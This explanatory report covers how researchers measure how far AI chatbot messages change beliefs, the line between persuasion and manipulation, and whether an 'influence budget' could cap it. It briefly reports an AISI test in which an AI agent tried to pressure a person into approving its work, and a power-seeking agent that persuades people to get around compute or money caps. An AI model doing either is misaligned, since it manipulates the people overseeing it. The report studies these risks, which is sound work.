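# Measuring how far AI messages change human beliefs, and where persuasion becomes manipulation

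## What a limit on influence would have to measure

AI persuasion occurs when text or speech produced by an AI system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Chat assistants, companion apps, customer service bots and social media all carry AI-produced text or speech. Hundreds of millions of people now encounter it daily, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors. Much of the resulting influence is benign or even useful, but some is not. Can anyone measure this influence well enough to cap it, as governments cap factory emissions? And can a measurement distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation, or does that require a moral judgment?

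Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move his pension savings from his employer's fund to a different one. On a scale from 0 to 100, he rates his agreement with "I should move my savings" at 35 before the conversation and 65 afterwards. The chatbot could have produced this change with an accurate comparison of the two funds' fees, past returns and transfer charges, or with a false claim that the offer closes at midnight. A measure that records only how far his rating moved would give 30 points in both cases.

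The example is made up, but it has real counterparts. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people faced financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral AI agent or a manipulative one. Urgency made up 3.0% of the strategies that the researchers counted in the financial conversations and 0.3% in the emotional ones. Fabricated information made up 3.9% and 1.9%. In the financial conversations, pleasure induction (29.8%) and diversion (23.1%) were far more common. The fake deadline is therefore a clear example of manipulation, but also an easy one because it is rather crude.

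### Belief, attitude, intention, behaviour

"Changing someone's mind" can mean changing a belief, an attitude, an intention or behaviour. A belief is something the user takes to be true, with more or less confidence, for example that the new fund charges less. An attitude is how far he is for or against something. An intention is his readiness to act. Behaviour is what an observer could see him do, such as signing the transfer form.

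A person can change on one of these without changing on the next. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) reviewed the research then available and found strong links between attitudes and behaviour only where the two matched closely, at least in their target and in the action concerned. We therefore learn little about whether the user will sign from his attitude towards saving for old age, and a good deal more from his attitude towards moving this pension into that fund. According to Ajzen, whose account the University of Pennsylvania's *Health Behavior and Health Education* summarises, even a favourable intention produces the behaviour only when the person feels able to carry it out, so a user who finds the transfer form baffling may leave his pension where it is.

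In experiments on AI persuasion, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, researchers generally ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they see the AI's text. But the pension provider and the user's family care about whether the user signs.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Influence, the broadest term, is any change in a person's beliefs or decisions that a message or conversation causes, intended or not. Persuasion is influence that a person or system seeks through communication. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the recipient can inspect and reject, like the accurate fee comparison. Manipulation bypasses or misuses the recipient's judgment, though theorists disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative.

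Deception, coercion and nudging are related terms. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as the midnight deadline does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion means forcibly narrowing someone's options, for example by threatening to freeze the user's account unless he makes the transfer. Nudging means changing how the options appear while leaving them all open, for example by having the "yes" box already ticked on a transfer page.

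Researchers define "persuasion" differently. Akbulut and colleagues use it for any influence directed at changing belief or behaviour, with manipulation as a harmful subset. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for legitimate influence, in which people get reasons they can examine and refuse, and contrasts it with manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping but not equivalent. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) reports that the predominant scheme in bioethics puts rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation everywhere in between. Readers should check which sense a paper uses, since "this model is highly persuasive" is a warning in the wide sense and close to a compliment in Simon's. This report uses the wide sense from here on because it suits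 measurement better: asking about agreement before and after a chat picks up honest and dishonest influence alike.

### Why cap influence at all

Proposals to limit AI systems often cap something countable, most commonly computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability for AI agents (systems that pursue goals fairly independently), gives the reasoning. An agent can't run without computing power, and with more of it, the agent can run more copies of itself, with more reasoning steps and more memory. Whoever controls the supply therefore has leverage over what the agent does, and much the same is true of money.

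But an agent can get around such a cap by persuading someone to act for it, for example to rent a server, lend it an account or make a phone call. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists social influence alongside computing power and money among the things that would help a misaligned, power-seeking system.

In the AI Village, a public project, AI agents with their own computers pursue long-running goals. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a harmless case of influence from 2025, when a small team of these agents set out to gather people to celebrate a story the agents had written. One venue cost $7,500, and the agents had no money. The project's staff told them to choose a park instead and found someone to livestream the event. A volunteer who had answered one agent's tweet hosted it, and 23 people came to the San Francisco gathering. A spending cap of zero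 would not have prevented this. A more troubling attempt at influence failed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an agent tried to pressure a real person into approving its work, and the person refused. The test conditions were permissive, so it remains unclear how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

An influence budget, a fixed upper limit on the total influence a system may exert over a person or a population in a given period, would cover this route too. Limits on things less tangible than chips have been proposed before. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes maximum "agency levels" for AI agents, with a mandatory stop above them, by analogy with emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material. An influence budget would depend on a working metric of influence, just as that scheme depends on one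 for agency.

The phrase "influence budget" already has another meaning in mathematical models of how opinions spread, where it is the amount of influence a persuader has available. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) simulates players who compete to shift opinion across a social network, and varies their budgets from 0.0001 to 10. The benefit of optimising how a player distributed its influence grew until the budget reached 0.1, and beyond that extra budget brought negative returns. So even in a simulation, where the researchers know both the budget and its effect exactly, the budget is a poor guide to the effect. A limit meant to protect people has to apply to the effect, or to something that reliably tracks it.

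### Four things an influence budget needs

To enforce such a limit, a regulator or a company would need:

1. a common unit, so that a changed view about a pension and a changed vote can go into the same account;
2. a reading that arrives before the harm does;
3. a rule for adding up readings over time and over people;
4. a baseline that says what the person would have believed anyway.

The sections on measurement test these one by one. The pension case already gives an idea of the difficulties.

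A limit of thirty points would not mean the same thing in every study. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven experiments on AI influence. One found a 40-point rise in people's error rate in a sabotage task, one a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories, and one a 13-point shift in belief among people who wrote social media posts with AI suggestions. All three figures are in percentage points, but these can be points on a scale of agreement or people per hundred, and there is no way to convert between them. It also isn't obvious that the conspiracy result should count toward the limit at all, since Bengio and colleagues describe it as arguably beneficial.

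Timing is another problem because, unlike chips, which an inspector can count before they are switched on, changes in belief can't be measured until the conversation has taken place. The available substitutes are trial conversations with volunteers before a model's release, and features of the model's text that might indicate its effect. Akbulut and colleagues tried both in a study with 10,101 participants, covering decisions about public policy, finance and health. Because research ethics ruled out harming the volunteers, the changes in belief and behaviour they recorded are only a proxy for real harm. Evaluators can inspect a model's text early, but the frequency of manipulative cues in it did not consistently predict how successful the influence was.

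Changes in belief can't simply be added across conversations. Suppose the pension user, who starts at 35 on the 100-point scale, has an equally effective conversation on four evenings. Four shifts of 30 points add up to 120, but he can rise only 65. Totals across people can also mislead. A million users moving one point each and 100,000 users moving ten points each give the same total, but there is no reason to expect the same consequences. A regulator can't simply ignore the small changes either. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society.

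A limit would also need a baseline, which is what the user would have believed without the conversation. He might have warmed to the new fund anyway after reading a newspaper article or talking to a colleague, in which case the chatbot did not cause all of the 30-point change. Nobody can observe this baseline for him. Experimenters instead randomly assign some people to a control group, which gets no persuasive message or a different one, and compare the groups' averages. This measures the average persuasive effect across many people, but not how much the chatbot changed any one person's belief.

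The measured effect also depends on the choice of control. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that themselves favoured one option, so the measured effect is only what the model added to the influence of the cards. In a trivia experiment tabulated by Bengio and colleagues, people's beliefs moved by 17 points after they talked with an AI system and by 9 after they talked with another person. Someone who regards ordinary human persuasion as the fair baseline would attribute 8 points to the AI, while someone who doesn't would attribute all 17. *Multiagent Social Influence* establishes the baseline directly by working out where opinions settle with no persuaders in the network, which no one can do for a real electorate or pension saver.

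### Size and wrongness

Even if engineers solved all four problems, the meter would still show 30 points for both the accurate comparison and the fake deadline. A budget of 20 points would rule out both conversations, and a budget of 40 would allow both. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because the changes it tracks may come from either kind of influence.

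An obvious fix is to count only manipulative conversations toward the limit, which requires someone to decide which ones those are. Bengio and colleagues set out the usual distinction, in which manipulation influences a person without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They call the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. This disagreement matters because monitoring a model for manipulative output requires a definition of it, and because measures against manipulation will probably also restrict educational, emotional and commercial uses that benefit people.

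Philosophers don't agree either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which forms of influence are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong, and describes rival answers to the first. It also raises the worry that purely informational influence might manipulate through the selection of what to present, so even the honest half of the pension case might be manipulative. If the fee comparison contains only true statements but omits that the old fund guarantees an income for life, the user chooses without the fact that mattered most.

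Looking at how things turn out does not settle the matter either. If the new fund does well, the fake deadline has made the user richer. If it does badly, the accurate comparison has made him poorer. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it subverts the person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change goes against the person's interests. (Some legal definitions look mainly at the outcome.)

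There is a case for an influence budget that caps all influence, without separating persuasion from manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, classes manipulation as a form of power, along with persuasion, coercion and physical force, and says that telling these apart is important and difficult. People often want limits on power whether or not its holder has abused it, and a company whose system moved millions of voters with sound arguments would have a lot of power. But the budget would cut off the accurate pension comparison at the same point as the fake deadline, and its supporters would have to defend that.

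## How an experiment turns a conversation into a number

Most published figures for AI persuasion come from some version of an experiment that randomly assigns people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three unusually large experiments of this kind, with a total of 76,977 participants, 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots) and 707 political issues. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so the total represents 42,357 individuals, all adults in the UK.

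### The procedure, step by step

A participant takes a short writing test, which screens out bots and people who type nonsense. She then gets one policy at random, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. She rates from 0 to 100 how far she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea (the researchers reverse this answer) and whether it would have good consequences. These three answers make up her prior rating. She also explains her view in her own words.

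Next, a computer assigns her to a group at random. Most participants talk to a model instructed to persuade them to support the policy. These conversations run for two to ten turns, and they lasted nine minutes on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A smaller control group chats with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, cats, office work or iPhones. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions again.

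The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. Suppose both groups start at an average of 48. After the chats, the first group averages 60 and the control group 51. The first group's average rose by 12 points, but the effect is 9 because the control group, who only talked about dogs, also rose by 3.

Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it means the groups differ at the start only by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. If people chose for themselves whether to discuss net zero with a chatbot, those who did might already have been growing more supportive of it.

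### What the control chat removes and what it leaves

The control chat lets researchers remove changes in belief that would have happened without the persuasive messages. Writing down your reasons for a view can make you less sure of it. People also answer the same question slightly differently the second time, and ten minutes at a screen may leave them bored or cheerful. These effects occur in both groups, so they cancel when the control group's average change is subtracted from the treatment group's.

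How much cancels out depends on what the control group does. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed their control groups an unrelated video, though some participants saw a blank page because a technical fault kept a campaign video from appearing. The measured effects therefore include any effect of chatting with a machine, whatever it argues. That effect is probably small, but the design can't separate it from the effect of the arguments.

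Subtracting the control group's change doesn't correct for inattention either, even though the control group also contains inattentive people. If one participant in five ignores the chatbot and the other four each move by 10 points, the average effect is 8 points. Researchers can screen out inattentive people, but the sample is then more attentive than the public. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, dense political argument with a chatbot outside a survey.

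A bias in the other direction comes from people saying what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who has just heard nine minutes of arguments for net zero can guess which answer would please the researchers when the same question appears again, while someone who chatted about cats has no such hint. Politeness therefore raises ratings only in the first group, which makes the measured persuasive effect too large. The models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, but it is hard not to notice when a chatbot keeps arguing for one side. Politeness is a less likely explanation for effects that last for weeks, which a later section covers.

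Dropouts can also bias the comparison. In the second experiment, 1.5% of the control group left after assignment without giving a final rating, compared with 4.9% of those who got GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model. If the model had annoyed the people who left, it would look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their results as if every dropout had kept their original opinion, and the main findings still held.

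### Six points can mean two different things

Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a person votes or signs a petition. A percentage point is then one person in a hundred, and interpreting the effect requires knowing how many people were left to convince.

DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced a measure for this in a 2007 study of how Fox News affected voting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, use it to compare very different studies. It is the persuasion rate:

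f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares that received the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it without a message. When y0 is unknown, researchers use yC instead.

In a chatbot experiment, everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group gets the message, so dividing by exposure doesn't change the result. If 40% of the control group and 46% of the treatment group support a policy, the difference is 6 points. Since 60% of the control group was unconvinced, the rate is 6/60, or 10%. If support is instead 80% and 86%, the difference is still 6 points, but only 20% of the control group was unconvinced. The rate is then 6/20, or 30%, because the message persuaded a larger share of the people who didn't already support the policy.

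Outside the lab, a measure of persuasion has to account for how many people received the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received the letter and 80% would have voted anyway, the mailing persuaded 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

Anyone setting an influence budget would have to choose between these measures. A cap of 8 percentage points would let a system convert 10% of the holdouts where support starts at 20%, and 40% of them where it starts at 80%. A cap on the persuasion rate would allow the same share of holdouts to be converted in both cases, but it would permit four times as many changed votes in the first. The right choice depends on whether the budget is meant to limit the persuader's strength or the number of changed votes.

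The persuasion rate also rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines what people usually mean by the rate as the share who act with the message among those who would not act without it. The formula gives this share if everyone assigned to the message receives it, nobody else does, and it dissuades nobody who would have acted without it. A chatbot may well dissuade some people. Suppose 40 out of 100 people support a policy at the outset. If the chatbot wins over 6 of the other 60 and loses no supporters, support rises to 46 and the rate is 10%. If it wins over 26 and loses 20 supporters, support also rises to 46 and the formula still gives 10%, although the true share is 43%.

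When only some people receive the message, the formula can also give too high a figure. According to the published abstract of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual measure often overstates the causal rate and can even exceed 100%. Suppose half of a town supports a candidate when a new channel arrives. Then 10% of the town starts watching it, and all of these viewers are opponents who switch. Support rises by 10 points. Dividing by the 10% who watched gives 100%, and dividing again by the 50% of the town that was unconvinced gives 200%. The second division is wrong because it assumes that half of the viewers already supported the candidate, when none did.

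### Why only averages can be read

Each person either has the conversation or doesn't, so a researcher sees only one of that person's two possible outcomes, as Jun and Lee note. An experiment can therefore show that support rose from 40 to 46 in a hundred, but not which six people the chatbot persuaded, or whether it persuaded 26 and repelled 20.

Averages, for their part, need a lot of people, because opinions vary so much more than a conversation changes them. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

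n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where d is the effect to be detected and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. With a standard deviation of 25, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, detecting an effect of 1 point takes about 9,800 people in each group.

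The prior rating reduces the number of people needed. If people's first answers correlate at 0.8 with their second ones, the first answers account for 64% of the variation (0.8 squared), and 36% remains as noise. Detecting a one-point effect then takes about 3,500 people per group. The number still grows with the square of the precision, so an effect of 10 points needs about 35 people per group and an effect of a tenth of a point needs about 350,000. Very small effects might matter across a whole population, but a tester who wants to detect them soon runs out of volunteers.

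By the same arithmetic, persuasion is hard for a meter to detect in a single user. The pension saver went from 35 to 65. If people in a control group average 50 both times, and the correlation between their two answers is 0.8, we would expect someone who first answers 35 to answer about 38 the second time, because unusually low answers tend to drift back towards the average. Individual answers vary around 38 with a standard deviation of 15, so about 95% of such people would answer between 9 and 67 without any persuasion. The saver's 65 is inside that range, so his 30-point jump might be noise, even though it is enormous by the standards of this research.

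Better questions would help somewhat. If they raised the correlation to 0.95, the range would shrink to roughly 20 to 51 and the saver's jump would stand out, but a shift of 10 points still would not. Researchers could also test a single user repeatedly, giving him persuasive chats on some topics and neutral ones on others, in random order. At a correlation of 0.8, detecting an average effect of 10 points on him would take about 35 conversations of each kind, with ratings before and after all 70. The result would still be an average over topics, so it wouldn't show how much the conversation about his pension changed his belief.

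So a budget can work like a car's fuel rating, but not like an electricity meter in each home. A fuel rating comes from tests under standard conditions, and individual drivers may never match it. Its usefulness depends on how much the result changes with the test conditions.

### What changed the result in the Levers study

Hackenburg and colleagues systematically varied the conditions, including the format, using models available by May 2025. Conversations clearly moved people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. Nine minutes of dialogue also contains more material than a 200-word message, so some of the advantage may come from length and some from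 the back-and-forth.

Model size mattered less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, using the same method for each. They found no reliable relationship among models that companies had finished with their own methods. Grok-3, which the researchers estimated was the largest model in the study, moved people by 9.05 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.76.

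The later stages of training, when developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more than size. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o outperformed the August 2024 version by 3.50 points, though the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers' fitted curve predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to be more persuasive. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds, then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.32 points to the open models' effect, which had been 7.3. It raised the effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added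 only 0.63 points to the effect of the companies' own models. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

A small model with the right training can be as persuasive as a large one, so limiting computing power may not limit influence as much as some people hoped.

The models' instructions also affected the results. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (beginning with a long stretch of sympathetic listening), did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may work better when humans use them, because people may find a machine's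 sympathy less convincing.

Personalisation, a common public worry since the Cambridge Analytica affair, added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than a point. The models received information such as a participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some experiments also age, education and party. Half a point could still matter across an electorate, but a campaign would gain more by changing the prompt.

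Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on their combination of AI model, training, prompt and personalisation. The average effect in these was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions.

### The cost in accuracy

More persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate conversations. To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. That is good enough for comparing conditions, but less so for judging any one claim.

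Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding shares were 56% and 70% in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third. In the 500 conversations selected for maximum persuasion, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

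The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make up facts whenever this would be more persuasive. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, although a fall in accuracy of this size is a problem for listeners even if it isn't what convinced them.

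A regulator can't judge from the persuasive effect how much of a conversation was true, because the model that invented facts on request scored about the same as the one that didn't. Accuracy has to be measured separately, but that requires only the text of the conversation.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

A persuasive effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what human persuaders achieve. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuasion, with 17,422 participants in total. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that is half a point, with a margin of uncertainty from about 1.2 points in favour of humans to 2.3 in favour of AI.

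About 76% of the variation between the results was more than chance would explain, so although AI was equal on average, it probably did better in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues could account for most of the differences by considering the model, format and topic together. But they had only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may be fitting noise. A reason to take this warning seriously is that the analysis found the old GPT-3 family more persuasive than GPT-4 once format and topic were held constant.

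The average also depends heavily on a single 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and others, which supplied nearly half of the participants. The newest model in any of the seven studies was Claude 3.7. The studies also measured different things, from policy support to whether people merely thought a message was effective.

Elections are a harder test, since many people have already made up their minds about the candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* on experiments around elections in the US, Canada and Poland, using 12 models. Conversations with AI shifted political attitudes, and the team compared these shifts with the effects of campaign advertisements in earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues object that those experiments had different participants and settings, so the advertisements might have performed differently on Lin's participants. Lin and colleagues also barred some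 models from using facts and evidence, and concluded that information is part of what makes AI persuasive. Chen and colleagues reasonably doubt this too, because a model barred from using facts could be worse at conversation generally, which would make facts look more important than they are.

Their own study compared AI with advertisements in the same experiment. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, chat with one of four models, or do neither. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

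On their second issue, a higher minimum wage, the video failed to play, so the researchers used a figure from their earlier study, where a video against the increase had an effect of 9.7 people in a hundred. When they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, which they describe as small, the figure fell to 5.9. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 is well above both. Still, the adjustment cut the video's estimated effect by almost 40%, which suggests how much the effect can depend on who is watching.

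These results show that a conversation with a 2025 model can persuade people who have agreed to take a survey more effectively than a standard campaign video, but not that the models argue better than the people who made the video. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, several times what anyone can say in 30 seconds. A fairer comparison would give the human as much time and a chance to reply. The next section describes one such comparison, with expert human persuaders.

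### One model, several numbers

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment, with newer models and 6,157 people. Everyone outside the control group talked with a chatbot that argued against their existing view. The researchers simply told some models to persuade. They gave others the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which was to rely on facts and evidence. The numbers below show how many people in a hundred came over to the chatbot's side, after subtracting the change in the control group.

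| Model | Plain instruction | Facts-and-evidence instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain instruction but last with the facts-and-evidence instruction. The estimates have standard errors of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, so the order of models with similar estimates means little. But GPT-5's drop is large, and its predecessor, GPT-4.1, showed a similar one in August. Pooled over all models, the facts-and-evidence instruction made no clear difference, whereas it was the best of eight instructions in the Levers study. Chen and colleagues speculate that the choice of models explains the disagreement.

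Chen and colleagues' 20.4 can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 11.76 points, because they asked for agreement on a five-step scale and then counted any support as 1 and everything else as 0. A move from neutral to mild support therefore counts in full, while a move from strong to mild opposition doesn't count at all, though it would be a large shift on a 0 to 100 scale.

The result also depends on the audience. In the Levers study, the average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among participants who had disagreed with the policy beforehand. In the maximum-persuasion conversations, the figures were 15.9 and 26.1. Part of the reason may be that people who disagree can rise further on the scale, since someone who already rates a policy at 90 can rise by 10 points at most.

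Results also vary with the topic and the direction of the argument. In the August experiment, the same four models moved opinion by 20.3 people in a hundred on tuition fees and by 13.6 on the minimum wage. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2 in a hundred when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. But opponents of each policy heard the arguments for it and supporters heard the arguments against it, so the gap may come from the models, from the kind of people they were talking to, or from the choice of two issues on which "in favour" happened to be the Democratic position.

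Country is the hardest of these influences to isolate. The Levers participants lived in the UK and those of Chen and colleagues in the US, but the two studies also used different models, issues, control conditions and scoring. Comparing elections in different countries doesn't isolate the effect of country either, because the candidates differ as well as the voters. Hölbling and colleagues found that the studies they pooled had recruited mainly in English-speaking countries, through online panels, so there is little evidence from most of the world.

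Some rankings do seem to hold across settings. Chen and colleagues found Claude models at or near the top and Grok models at or near the bottom on both issues and in both experiments, after averaging over the two instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which paid online panels and representative samples ranked messages in much the same way, though effect sizes might differ. A tester can therefore say with some confidence that one model persuades more than another under the same conditions. A claim like "this model moves people by 10 points" is much harder to justify, because the figure also depends on the instructions, audience, topic and scale.

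For a regulator, the choice of instructions is probably the most troublesome of these, because a developer can exploit it. If the law capped persuasion at 15 people in a hundred, GPT-5 would pass with the facts-and-evidence instruction (11.0) and fail with the plain one (20.4). The regulator could test many instructions and count the highest result, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they looked for their most persuasive combination, but a customer may later write a more persuasive instruction than any that was tested.

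## Whether words, claims and speed can serve as the meter

A company can't observe a user's beliefs changing during a conversation with its chatbot, but it can count the words the chatbot writes and the factual claims it makes, and time its replies. A limit on any of these would apply regardless of the instructions a customer had given the model, but it would be useful only if less text also meant less persuasion. The best evidence comes from a study designed mainly to test whether any human can still out-persuade AI.

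### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) randomly matched participants with either an AI model or a human persuader. The team, mostly from Oxford University and AISI, used much the same procedure as the Levers study. The conversations covered ten UK policies and lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information, because that instruction had worked best in the Levers study.

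To find good human persuaders, the researchers started with ordinary online survey workers, then ran a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth. The debaters they recruited had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone argued for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

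The best random survey workers could win £10, while the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The table's last two columns are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
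| 132 random survey workers | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

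The AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters comes from pooling its results across three experiments. In the experiment that included those debaters, the AI led by 6.0 points.

For the coaching, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, look at their own transcripts marked with how far each conversation had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

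No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. The humans' lower results were not simply due to choosing the wrong kind of appeal. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening more than on facts, but these were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

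The setting may have favoured the AI somewhat. The humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a doctor might do better.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI's obvious advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply after a delay of under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore added a throttled AI, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

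Delaying a reply is easy, but limiting its length was harder than one might expect. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, and some consistently wrote too much. So the researchers gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

Here E is the desired average, M is the model's average to date and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words at the halfway point and the desired average is 51, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5, or 42 words. The final average was 55 words. This method controls only the average, so individual messages can still be long. A company could instead cut messages off after a fixed number of words, but some answers would end mid-sentence.

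The throttled AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one. Its estimated difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The conversations lasted about as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain the AI's drop in persuasiveness.

This is good evidence that throughput matters, but it is less encouraging for a cap. The normal AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the throttled AI 350, estimated by multiplying the average words per reply by the average number of turns. The throttle removed more than 80% of the text but only about 30% of the persuasive effect, which fell from about 14 points to just under 10. That might satisfy a regulator who wanted AI to be no more persuasive than a coached debating champion, but it would not satisfy one who worried about AI having millions of conversations at that level of persuasiveness.

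The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it can't show what either does alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, a pause between messages might help even without a word limit.

Research on length alone is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to write less can make it less persuasive. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), longer arguments also persuaded more, but the audience was other language models, which may not respond as people do.

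*Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations reduced belief even when the model was concise, but had no effect when it had to argue without counterevidence. This suggests that the content of the text mattered more than its length.

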